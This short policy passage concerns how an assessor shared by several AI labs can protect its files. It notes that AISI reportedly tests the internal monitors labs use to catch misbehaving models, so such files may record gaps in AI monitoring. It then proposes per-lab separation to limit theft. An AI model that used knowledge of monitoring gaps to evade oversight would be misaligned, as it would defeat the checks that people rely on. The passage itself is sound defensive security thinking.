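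Public bodies already face this problem. AISI reported in July 2026 that it was testing the internal monitors that frontier AI companies use to catch misbehaving models. Its files may therefore describe gaps in more than one company's monitoring, though not necessarily in how the companies protect their weights.

An assessor shared by five labs can avoid much of the danger by using a separate team, computer and key for each lab and storing each file at the lab it describes. A spy who got one lab's file would still have to break in separately for each of the other four. The assessor would lose some of the benefit of seeing several labs, because its teams might not notice that three of them relied on the same careless supplier. It could recover part of this benefit by letting one small group compare the labs' lists of suppliers with the labs' names removed.

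Sharing an assessor among labs also makes the assessor more independent. One that earns a fifth of its income from each lab can risk angering a client more easily than a firm with only one. But each new lab's file makes the whole collection more attractive to steal, so the assessor should tell its current clients before it accepts another and let them withdraw their files if they object.
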